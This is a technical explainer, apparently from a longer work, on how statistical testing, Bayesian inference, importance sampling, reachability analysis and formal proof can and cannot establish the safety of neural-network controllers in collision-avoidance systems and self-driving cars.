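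Finally, the controller must stay the same throughout the series. A developer who collects 3 million clean runs on each of twelve successive versions has 36 million clean runs, but the limit for the twelfth version is still one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing one. They were writing about conventional programs, in which engineers can inspect the lines they changed, whereas retraining a network leaves no such lines to inspect.

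In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a way to keep some of the evidence from runs made before a change. They treat the failure rates before and after the change as two unknowns, and the assessor states how the two are likely to be related. The earlier runs count only as far as the assessor can justify that statement. Otherwise the developer has to start testing again, which can take a long time. Katz and colleagues report that engineers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between changing the logic and re-evaluating it.

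Testing several versions of a controller can also raise the chance of wrongly accepting one above 5%. A controller that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If a developer trains and tests 20 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing the chosen version again on 30,000 new random scenarios would bring the chance of wrongly accepting it back to 5%. The scenarios have to be new because developers often add failed cases to the training data, and a network may then pass those cases without improving elsewhere.

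### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose failure probability must be at most $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. That is 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that test budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

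They also examine ways to avoid so much testing, such as reliability growth models, which use the improvement from past repairs to predict the failure rate after the latest one. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that receives ten inputs per second would need a probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. If the program kept improving at the same pace, it would need 23 repairs to reach that level, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

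Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. Testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

Running tests faster than real time helps most with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. They note that flight controllers receive ten or more inputs per second. Aircraft encounters are much rarer, so a simulation campaign can reach the required number of failure-free encounters quickly.

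Another option is to install two controllers. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify independence at this level by experiment, because measuring how often such rare joint failures occur would take as much testing as before. Two networks trained on the same examples may well fail in the same situations.

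Littlewood and Strigini consider it reasonable to require a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour for a critical aircraft system. They calculate that a system with this rate has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They conclude that there was no way to validate this rate for complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence.

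This argument applies to neural networks as well as to other software, because it treats the software as a black box and counts only failures and running time. Its conclusion depends on how much other evidence there is. In the mailing list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who defends the conclusion of a similar calculation for cars when an assessor's only evidence of safety is how far the vehicle has driven without an accident.

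### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows more about a system than its test record shows. Bayesian inference combines this other knowledge with the test results. The assessor first uses it to assign a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior distribution), then updates these probabilities with the test results. If the tests produce few or no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and an assessor can seldom justify one shape over another.

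Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor might state only 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some goal $\varepsilon$. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the tests.

For a clean record, this least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates. It places the assessor's confidence $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining $1-\theta$ goes just above the limit $p$ that the assessor wants to establish, because an unacceptable rate is hardest to detect when it is only slightly too high. After $n$ clean miles,

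$$P(\text{rate} \le p) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}.$$

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a self-driving car. The claim it assesses is that the car causes no more fatal events per mile than human drivers in the United States, whose rate was $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ in 2013. The developer's goal is a rate a hundred times lower.

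With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, the odds that it does start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so failure-free driving must raise the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, the factor is 171, and the car needs 476 million failure-free miles. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million.

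The reduction from 275 to 69 million miles therefore comes from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who was already 95% confident would need no miles. But no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the prior contains no information about lower rates.

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one fatality raises the total mileage the car needs from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. They assume that no car can have a fatality rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. After a fatality, the least favourable prior moves the 90% probability to this lowest rate, at which a fatality would be extremely unlikely. If the developer redesigns the car after the accident, the earlier miles may not count.

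Prior confidence also needs evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. Neural network controllers have little such history, so the confidence may have to come from a simple conventional subsystem that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the network fails.

Even with this method, showing that a system meets aviation's target of at most one failure in a billion hours takes about 750 million failure-free hours, assuming 90% prior confidence that the rate is a hundred times lower.

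### Importance sampling

To estimate a very low failure rate, rather than just set a limit on it, testers need to see failures. Katz and colleagues note that a near mid-air collision probability of $10^{-9}$ takes billions of simulated encounters to estimate. Importance sampling, which oversamples dangerous scenarios and corrects for this with weights, reduces the number. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. The estimate from $n$ runs is

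$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves a fast intruder and a slow aircraft, and that the controller fails in 1% of these encounters. The failure rate is then one in 100,000, and 10,000 random runs would most likely produce no failures. If half of the 10,000 runs are instead encounters of this type, the tester can expect about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.002 / 10{,}000$, again one in 100,000. Ordinary random sampling would need 5 million runs to produce as many failures.

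The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the tester does not know about another kind of failure. Suppose the controller also fails whenever two aircraft descend through the same altitude while turning, which happens in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate is now 11 in 100,000. But the tester's sampling distribution, designed around fast intruders, includes such an encounter only once in a million runs, so 99% of campaigns with 10,000 runs contain none. The tester then reports about one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14%, when the true rate is 11 times higher. The standard error does not reflect the missed failures because it is calculated from the same runs.

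In the remaining 1% of campaigns, one of these encounters appears. Its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, which is about 90 times too high. The average estimate over many campaigns is correct, but the estimate from almost any one campaign is misleading. Ordinary random sampling would have found this kind of failure in 63% of campaigns with the same number of runs.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sampling distribution can be difficult and recommend the cross-entropy method. The method samples runs from a trial distribution, keeps those that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. This concentrates the runs around failures it has already approached, so it can still miss an unknown failure region. A common safeguard is to draw some runs from the real distribution. If 10% of runs are drawn this way, no run's importance weight can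 exceed 10.

Clean runs from a biased distribution do not justify the 3/n bound for real use. If no weight exceeds 10, the limit is $30/n$.

### The statistics of scenario-based testing

Car developers often divide the operational design domain into types of scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and test each type separately. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a paper that Strigini co-wrote, argue that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop and no way to turn its coverage measures into an estimate of the remaining risk. They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario drawn at random from real use. If type $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the scenarios in use, and the car fails in a proportion $p_i$ of them, this probability is

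$$p = \sum_i s_i\, p_i.$$

A developer who tests every type thoroughly can estimate each $p_i$, but also needs the shares $s_i$ to calculate the total.

Zhao and colleagues also ask whether scenario-based testing makes a car safer than the same number of random tests would. In their model, the car has one fault, and engineers repair it perfectly if any test reveals it. In an example with 100 types of scenario and 10,000 tests, scenario-based testing runs each type 100 times, while random testing runs each type in proportion to how often it occurs in use. The fault causes a failure in 1% of scenarios of one type.

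| Share of that type in use | Expected failure rate after scenario-based testing | Expected failure rate after random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7 in a million | 9.0 in a million |
| 10% | 370 in a million | 0.05 in a million |

Scenario-based testing does better when the faulty type is rare in use and much worse when it is common. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always superior. The example also shows that scenario-based testing can be more likely to miss the failures that matter most on the road. The assumption of a perfect repair is doubtful for a retrained network.

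The paper also proposes a check on simulators. Developers estimate the failure rate from road tests and from simulation, and accept the simulator if they can be highly confident that the two rates are close enough. In an invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), as do 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developers want 95% confidence that the rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. They improve the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and narrowly passes. From a further 50,000 runs, they estimate that the simulated rate is between 2.69% and 2.98%.

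That narrow range describes the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone put the real rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and more simulated runs cannot narrow this range without other evidence that the simulator is accurate. The permitted difference of 2 percentage points is also more than half the rate the developers are trying to measure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check works poorly for rare failures. A small road sample would usually contain none, and an inaccurate simulator could still agree with it. They leave a Bayesian version that includes evidence about the simulator's quality to future work.

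### A 2026 proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a two-stage certification procedure. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer must then show that the network meets this limit. This separates the decision about acceptable risk from the measurement, and fixes the limit before anyone has seen the results.

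The measurement uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

1. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly and creates many randomly disturbed copies.
2. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they do not.
4. From the fitted distribution, it calculates the probability that a wrong answer's score crosses a set threshold.
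5. gRoMA averages the results over many images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. They illustrate the full procedure with an automatic braking system for cars and a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, but report no measured failure rate for that system.

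Agreement within 1% is weak evidence about a limit ten million times smaller. To estimate a probability of $10^{-9}$ from a normal distribution, RoMA has to extrapolate to six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand samples can show whether the middle of the distribution looks normal, but they contain almost no information about values that far out. Levy and Perl warn that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normal, and that random sampling may miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs, which could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

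Levy and Perl write that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but do not give the number. For a margin of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, it is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, even if the network never fails. At a million samples per second, that would take 73,000 years. The simple bound for failure-free runs requires far fewer samples, but still 4.6 billion independent ones.

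The procedure also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in clear images. Its result is a probability per disturbed image, while the limit is per hour of driving. Converting between them depends on how many images the car processes per hour and how strongly their errors are correlated. A single misclassified image may also be harmless if the next one is classified correctly, so the certificate describes an open-loop property rather than the safety of the car.

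Levy and Perl require a new certificate after every material update. An outside body could repeat the test because it is automatic and requires no access to the network's weights, but the developer would need a full new set of samples each time.

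## Why passing tests do not cover the cases between them

A long series of failure-free runs puts an upper bound on how often a controller is likely to fail, but the controller could still fail in rare cases between the ones tested. To show that it is safe in every case, developers need a reason why starting states near that of a passing run must also pass.

### How far a passing run reaches

Call a run's smallest distance to the unsafe set, which falsification tools use as its score, its margin. Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the starting state. If a run from $x$ has margin $m$, the margin $\rho(y)$ of a run from any other start $y$ satisfies

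$$\rho(y) \;\ge\; m - L\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

This is positive whenever $y$ is closer to $x$ than $m/L$, so one run clears every start within that radius.

Two runs are enough to prove that the invented braking car, without its fault, is safe from every permitted starting speed. Its margin is the distance left of the 45 metres when it stops, and this changes by at most 3.15 metres for each m/s of starting speed. From 16 m/s the car stops after 16 metres, with a margin of 29 metres, so it also stops in time from every speed within 9.2 m/s of 16, up to the limit of 25. From 5 m/s the margin is 43.4 metres, so the car stops in time from every speed between 0 and 18.8 m/s.

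When it starts at 5 or 16 m/s, the faulty car gives the same results as the car without the fault, because it never enters the faulty band, but it crashes when it starts at 24.35 m/s. The proof fails for this car because the value of $L$ is wrong, and no number of runs can establish the correct value. Two runs with very different margins show that $L$ is large, but similar margins do not show that it is small everywhere.

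Engineers therefore have to calculate a bound on $L$ from the network and the plant. If a small difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most $K$ in one control step, it can grow by at most $K^H$ in $H$ steps. Fault-free braking never increases the difference between two speeds, so $K$ is 1 for the speed. The three-neuron braking network described earlier contains the fault and changes its command by up to 160 m/s² for each m/s of speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds, $K = 1 + 0.1 \times 160 = 17$, and the bound after five steps is 1.4 million. The system may still be safe, but with a bound this large, each passing run rules out failure only for states very close to the one tested.

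Even with a useful $L$, the number of runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Testing 100 values on each of the five continuous inputs of ACAS Xu takes $100^5$, or 10 billion, runs, which would last about four months at a thousand runs per second. Neighboring distance values on this grid are 614 feet apart, more than the 500-foot radius of the collision zone. Halving the gaps on all five inputs multiplies the number of runs by about 32. For a controller that reads 128 pixels, even two brightness levels per pixel give $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, images.

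### Controllers that switch between actions

A controller that chooses among a few actions may have no valid $L$. Clavière and colleagues note that the ACAS Xu networks and the equations of motion respond gradually to changes in their inputs, but the choice of the best-scoring advisory does not. Where two scores tie, an arbitrarily small change in the inputs can switch the command.

Suppose two encounters differ only by an inch in the intruder's position, and the controller commands a strong left turn in the first and a strong right turn in the second. After ten seconds at 1,000 feet per second, the aircraft would be more than 5,000 feet further left in the first encounter than in the second. Starting the encounters a thousandth of an inch apart would not reduce this difference, so no finite $L$ describes the aircraft's path. The switch is harmless if both turns avoid the intruder, but testing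 one encounter shows the result of only one turn.

In their analysis of ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran found a near mid-air collision and consider a jump in the network's input a likely cause. A few seconds before the near collision, the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are equivalent angles at opposite ends of the network's input range. At that moment, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

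The covering argument can still work within a group of starting states that all lead to the same sequence of commands, because the paths in the group differ only through the equations of motion. Developers first have to show that the commands are the same throughout the group, which requires analysing the network over whole regions of inputs.

### Following sets of states forwards

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, or every state that can lead to a given one. Clavière and colleagues work forwards from a box of possible starting states and repeat three steps for each second of the encounter:

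1. They use the equations of motion to calculate a box that contains every state the aircraft can be in during that second, and a tighter one for the end of it.
2. They pass the box of states at the start of that second through the network as intervals instead of single numbers, which gives a range for each advisory's score.
3. They keep every advisory that could have the best score, and follow a separate box for each.

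If no box touches the collision zone before the encounter ends, every starting point in the original box is safe at every instant, not only at one-second intervals.

With five advisories and 20 steps, the number of boxes could reach $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion. The team therefore merges the closest boxes that share an advisory until at most five remain. A merged box also contains states that no aircraft can reach, so a box that touches the collision zone may be a false alarm.

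For two aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, the team divided the possible starts into 198,764 cells. Whenever the analysis could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight smaller cells, and split those once more if necessary. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3% of the starts safe, but only about 75% of those in which the intruder approached from the left or right. The remaining starts may be safe or unsafe, so they are good candidates for further simulation or falsification.

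More precise shapes reduce the number of false alarms. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used star sets, which, unlike boxes, keep track of how the variables depend on each other. They proved safety in all ten of their test cases, including seven with an intruder approaching from the side. Each case covers a region of starting positions, in one example 10,000 feet long and 400 feet wide. But the cases use only the 5 of the 45 networks that apply at equal altitude, and the team states that the cases do not cover the whole state space.

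### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and heading to a grid before giving them to the networks. One run of a network then gives the advisory for every state in a grid cell, so they did not have to pass sets of states through the network.

Their search starts from the collisions. In the first attempt, they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. At this resolution, 1,267,200 cases cover every possible near mid-air collision (NMAC). For each case, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force. It runs the networks on the grid cells in that region and keeps only the cells in which the controller would have issued that advisory. Then it goes back another second. If no states remain, no path leads to that collision. If the program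 reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from the start of an encounter to a collision.

Such a path shows a failure only of the rounded system, so they replayed each one on the original, unrounded system. If the aircraft passed safely in the replay, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process eventually produces either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a failure of the original one.

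Even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight, the search found real failures of the original system, usually within a minute. One was an induced NMAC, a kind of failure that a risk ratio can hide. The own aircraft was already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the controller turned it back into that path.

Earlier researchers tested these networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) probability of about one in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that those simulations could not show whether the noise or the controller caused the NMACs. The failures under ideal conditions show that the controller alone can cause them.

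### What random simulation missed

To compare the two methods, Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal conditions. They drew starting states evenly from the full operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight and another 100 batches in which the vertical separation changed during the encounter.

| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
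|---|---|---|
| Average failures per batch of random runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a failure, random runs | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a failure, backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

When the vertical separation changes, the aircraft collide only if they are at the same altitude when they come close horizontally, so random starts rarely produce a collision. An average of 0.07 means seven failures in 100 batches, so about 93% of the batches contained none. A developer who ran one such batch would probably see 1.5 million encounters without a failure, and could then use the 3/n rule to claim a failure rate below 2 in a million. That statistical claim would be correct, since the measured rate was about 1 in 21 million, but the universal claim that the controller never fails would be false.

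The random runs were also misleading about where the controller fails. In the failed level-flight runs, the own aircraft averaged 133.4 feet per second and the intruder 997.8. (One sentence in the paper describes the own aircraft as the faster one, which contradicts these averages.) The backward search found a level-flight failure with the own aircraft at 881.6 feet per second, although a developer might conclude from the 150 million random level encounters that the controller is safe above 500.

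Bak and Tran then looked for a speed range in which they could prove safety. Their search found no path to a collision when the own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It used a grid with steps of 250 feet in position and 50 feet per second in speed, and checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They found a real failure between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, at 964.1 feet per second.

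The proof applies only to the controller with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. For the original networks at the same speeds, it is only an encouraging sign. The speed range also has limited practical value, since few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h).

Fixing both speeds makes the problem much easier. With the own aircraft at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about a minute on 128 virtual processors, or about two processor hours. Julian and Kochenderfer had needed 227 processor hours, roughly a hundred times as much, for a simpler system with smaller networks at the same speeds. However, their slower method can include sensor errors and pilot delay.

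### A taxiing controller that reads images

Controllers that read images are harder to analyse because nobody can easily define the set of all images that look like a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* addresses this with a second network, a generator, that produces runway images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent other differences between images, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

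After the controller passed simulations from nine starting positions, the team divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the smallest and largest steering command that any generated image could cause, then used these limits to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. They worked backwards from the cells outside the runway to identify the starting cells from which the aircraft could never leave the runway.

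The aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn. A second calculation followed the possible states forwards from all positions on the runway with heading errors below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, all of these states were in a small region near the centre, and they stayed there. The nine simulations had suggested this behaviour, but the analysis established it for every start in that range.

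The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. The team trained it on 10,000 simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, then measured how far each training image was from the closest generated one. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. This check doesn't measure how well the generator covers images outside the training set, such as those with fresh skid marks or different weather.

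In earlier adaptive stress testing, small pixel changes steered an aircraft with this type of controller off course. That result does not contradict the proof, which covers only images the generator can produce, because the generator may not be able to produce the altered images. The proof applies to real operation only if the generator can produce the images the camera will deliver, and analyzing the network cannot establish that.

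### Testing every point on a grid

If a controller has few inputs, developers can run it on every point of a grid and correct the errors they find. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this at the German Aerospace Center for two simplified collision avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Each has a lookup table that gives the required advisory at every grid point.

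The team trained 40 networks for the horizontal system and 9 for the vertical one, then tested them at every grid point. The horizontal networks gave the right advisory at 99.65% of 2.2 million points, and the vertical networks at 97.77% of 36.5 million. The team stored the correct advisory for each remaining point in a small correction table. The system checks this table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. This combination, which the team calls a Safety Net, agrees with the original table at every grid point, however accurate the network is.

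Checking only the grid points gives no guarantee for the states between them. The faulty braking car brakes correctly at all 251 speeds from 0 to 25 m/s in steps of 0.1, but fails between two of them. Rounding the inputs at run time prevents this failure. If the car rounds each speed reading to the nearest 0.1 m/s, a reading of 21.15, which is inside the faulty band, becomes 21.1 or 21.2, and the network brakes. The network then receives only the 251 speeds already checked, so the checks cover everything it can do.

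Christensen and colleagues' systems round each state to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory. Every answer the network can give has therefore been checked, but an advisory that is right at the grid point may be wrong for the actual state. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the direction to the intruder, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. With that spacing, rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, which misplaces an intruder 5,000 feet away by about 390 feet. The original tables reduce such errors by interpolating between grid points. Christensen's team leaves a guarantee for the intervals between points to future work.

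Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that covered the intervals without rounding. Its developers divided the states at equal altitude and fixed speeds into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. If they could not confirm agreement in a box, they added that box to the correction table.

Both versions guarantee only agreement with the table, which is an open-loop property. Rounding also makes closed-loop safety easier to check, because developers can apply a backward search like Bak and Tran's to the rounded controller.

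Developers also have to repeat the sweep on the deployed code, which is practical for these small systems. At the speed the team measured on a desktop processor, sweeping the vertical system would take about half an hour.

As published, both Safety Nets take more space than a plain list of the same advisories. The horizontal one takes 4.76 mebibytes (MiB) and the vertical one 222.83. A list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 for the vertical one, and it would give the same answers without a network. The full ACAS X table takes at least 4,096 MiB, but it has far more grid points than these simplified systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB. They also estimate that a full-scale horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion grid points per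 network instead of 53,792, so compression may be more useful there.

### The limits of proof

Verification tools have improved, but they still handle only a small part of what developers want to prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest comparison of tools for open-loop properties and still describes neural network verification as an open problem. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

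A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time carried no penalty. These rules favour tools that leave a question open when they cannot answer it reliably. Splitting a problem can go on for a very long time, and each set of test problems had a total limit of six hours.

Closed-loop proofs are harder still. In the 2026 contest for neural network control systems, four tools worked on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). One benchmark is a cruise control network with five layers of 20 neurons. The tool has to show that when the car ahead brakes, the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The following car's starting speed may vary only between 30 and 30.2 m/s. Sasaki and colleagues write that obstacles remain to applying such methods to the very large networks in many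 real applications.

Clavière and colleagues point out that the closed-loop safety problem is undecidable for plants with nonlinear dynamics, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however fast the computer. Tools therefore calculate sets of reachable states larger than the true ones, and the result is sometimes inconclusive. A developer can often get an answer by splitting the starting set further, but this takes more computing time.

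Researchers also simplify the plant to make the calculation manageable. Clavière and colleagues acknowledge that their model unrealistically has aircraft respond instantly to a new command. Manzanas Lopez's team ran the controller every two seconds instead of every second. One of the four tools in the closed-loop contest, immrax, treats the controller as updating its command continuously. A proof may not hold when such an assumption is false. The two runs that prove the fault-free car safe assume that its brakes respond immediately, but with a delay of 0.3 seconds the same car crashes from 25 m/s. Simulation has the same weakness, but developers can usually add a delay or a manoeuvring intruder to a simulation more easily than to a proof.

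Rounding causes a further difficulty, because many tools analyse networks as if their arithmetic were exact, while the deployed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026 because an earlier allowance for rounding errors could have made two contradictory answers both count as correct. One tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample valid only within the allowance. The organisers now run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software, but they acknowledge that cases very close to a limit may still give a different result on another implementation.

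Finally, a proof needs a precise requirement. Safety Nets take theirs from the lookup table, but no such table exists for runway images. Even a requirement that is easy to state may be hard to express in a form a tool accepts. The competition's original file format could not express properties that involve running the same network twice, such as ACAS Xu giving the same advice at −180 and 180 degrees. A version introduced in 2026 can, but someone still has to identify the requirement.

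## How simulation results compare with flights and road use

Every simulation result and proof described so far holds for a set of equations, and three kinds of error can make it wrong about the machine in use. The simulator may not follow its mathematical model correctly. With the invented braking car, for example, the program might miscalculate the stopping distance. The real machine may also behave differently from the simulated one, as it would if the car's brakes responded late. Finally, the machine may encounter situations that the tests left out, such as a wet road when every test used a dry one.

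### A highway model and its simulator

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a neural network that controls a car's speed in a single highway lane. The organisers of a research challenge had supplied a written specification and the simulator highway-env. The team turned the specification into equations and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that a car obeying a certain rule never hits the car ahead, however long the trip lasts.

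The rule compares stopping distances. Let $x_c$ and $v_c$ be the position and speed of the controlled car, $x_f$ and $v_f$ those of the car in front, and $L$ the length of a car. The controlled car can always brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the car in front may brake as hard as $b_{\max}$. The controlled car can still avoid a crash by braking if

$$x_c + \frac{v_c^2}{2\,b_{\min}} + L \;<\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}.$$

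Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The following car needs 50 metres to stop and the lead car needs 25, so the gap between them must be more than 25 metres. To hold speed instead of braking, the controller must also allow for the distance the car covers before the next decision, which adds 20 metres if decisions are up to a second apart.

The proof covers any controller that follows the rule, so it covers a neural network only if the network follows it. The proof did not apply to the networks supplied with the challenge, because their actions meant something different in the simulator. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's settings it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake"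 would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would speed up to reach it.

Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose actions matched the specification, and reported in a June 2025 talk that it had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary simulations. A verification tool then searched for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network broke the rule. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. In another 1,000 simulations, the car in front braked hard and the controlled car had the weakest permitted brakes. The controlled car crashed in 996 of them, although every simulation started from a state in which a crash was avoidable.

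Prebet and colleagues trace these failures to the simulator. It moves the other cars using a formula devised to study traffic congestion, which rarely makes them brake hard. It also gave the controlled car full braking power every time, although the specification allows less, and probably started its runs from only a small part of the permitted range. The network therefore had little chance to learn how to handle an emergency, and ordinary simulations were unlikely to reveal the problem.

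The team trained a second network in traffic where other cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with hard-braking traffic, but the verification tool found 11,059 regions in which the network broke the rule. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. These counts do not mean that the second network was worse than the first, because the tool checked it with up to five cars instead of two and the runs started from states already known to be dangerous.

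In 221 of these cases, the car crashed in the simulator even if it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. These false crashes occurred because the simulator uses Euler's method, which advances the cars in short steps and treats their speed as constant during each one. If the invented car's simulator used this method with steps of 0.1 seconds, a car braking from 25 m/s would need 40.3 metres to stop instead of 39.1, so it would hit an obstacle 40 metres away that it would miss under the exact equations. With shorter steps, the false crashes in the highway simulator disappeared, while almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

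The theorem about the rule is still true, but its guarantee applies to neither network because neither obeys the rule. Prebet and colleagues treat the specification as correct and the simulator as faulty, but acknowledge that in other projects the mistake may be in the model. Even perfect agreement between the specification and the simulator would not show that either describes a real car.

### Flight tests of ACAS Xa

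Aircraft developers have long checked simulations against flights. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X intended to replace TCAS, chooses its advisories from a numeric table, not a neural network. Its tests are therefore a precedent for checking learned controllers, but not evidence that they are safe.

Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The team used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools. The flights also revealed several performance problems and showed what pilots thought of the alerts.

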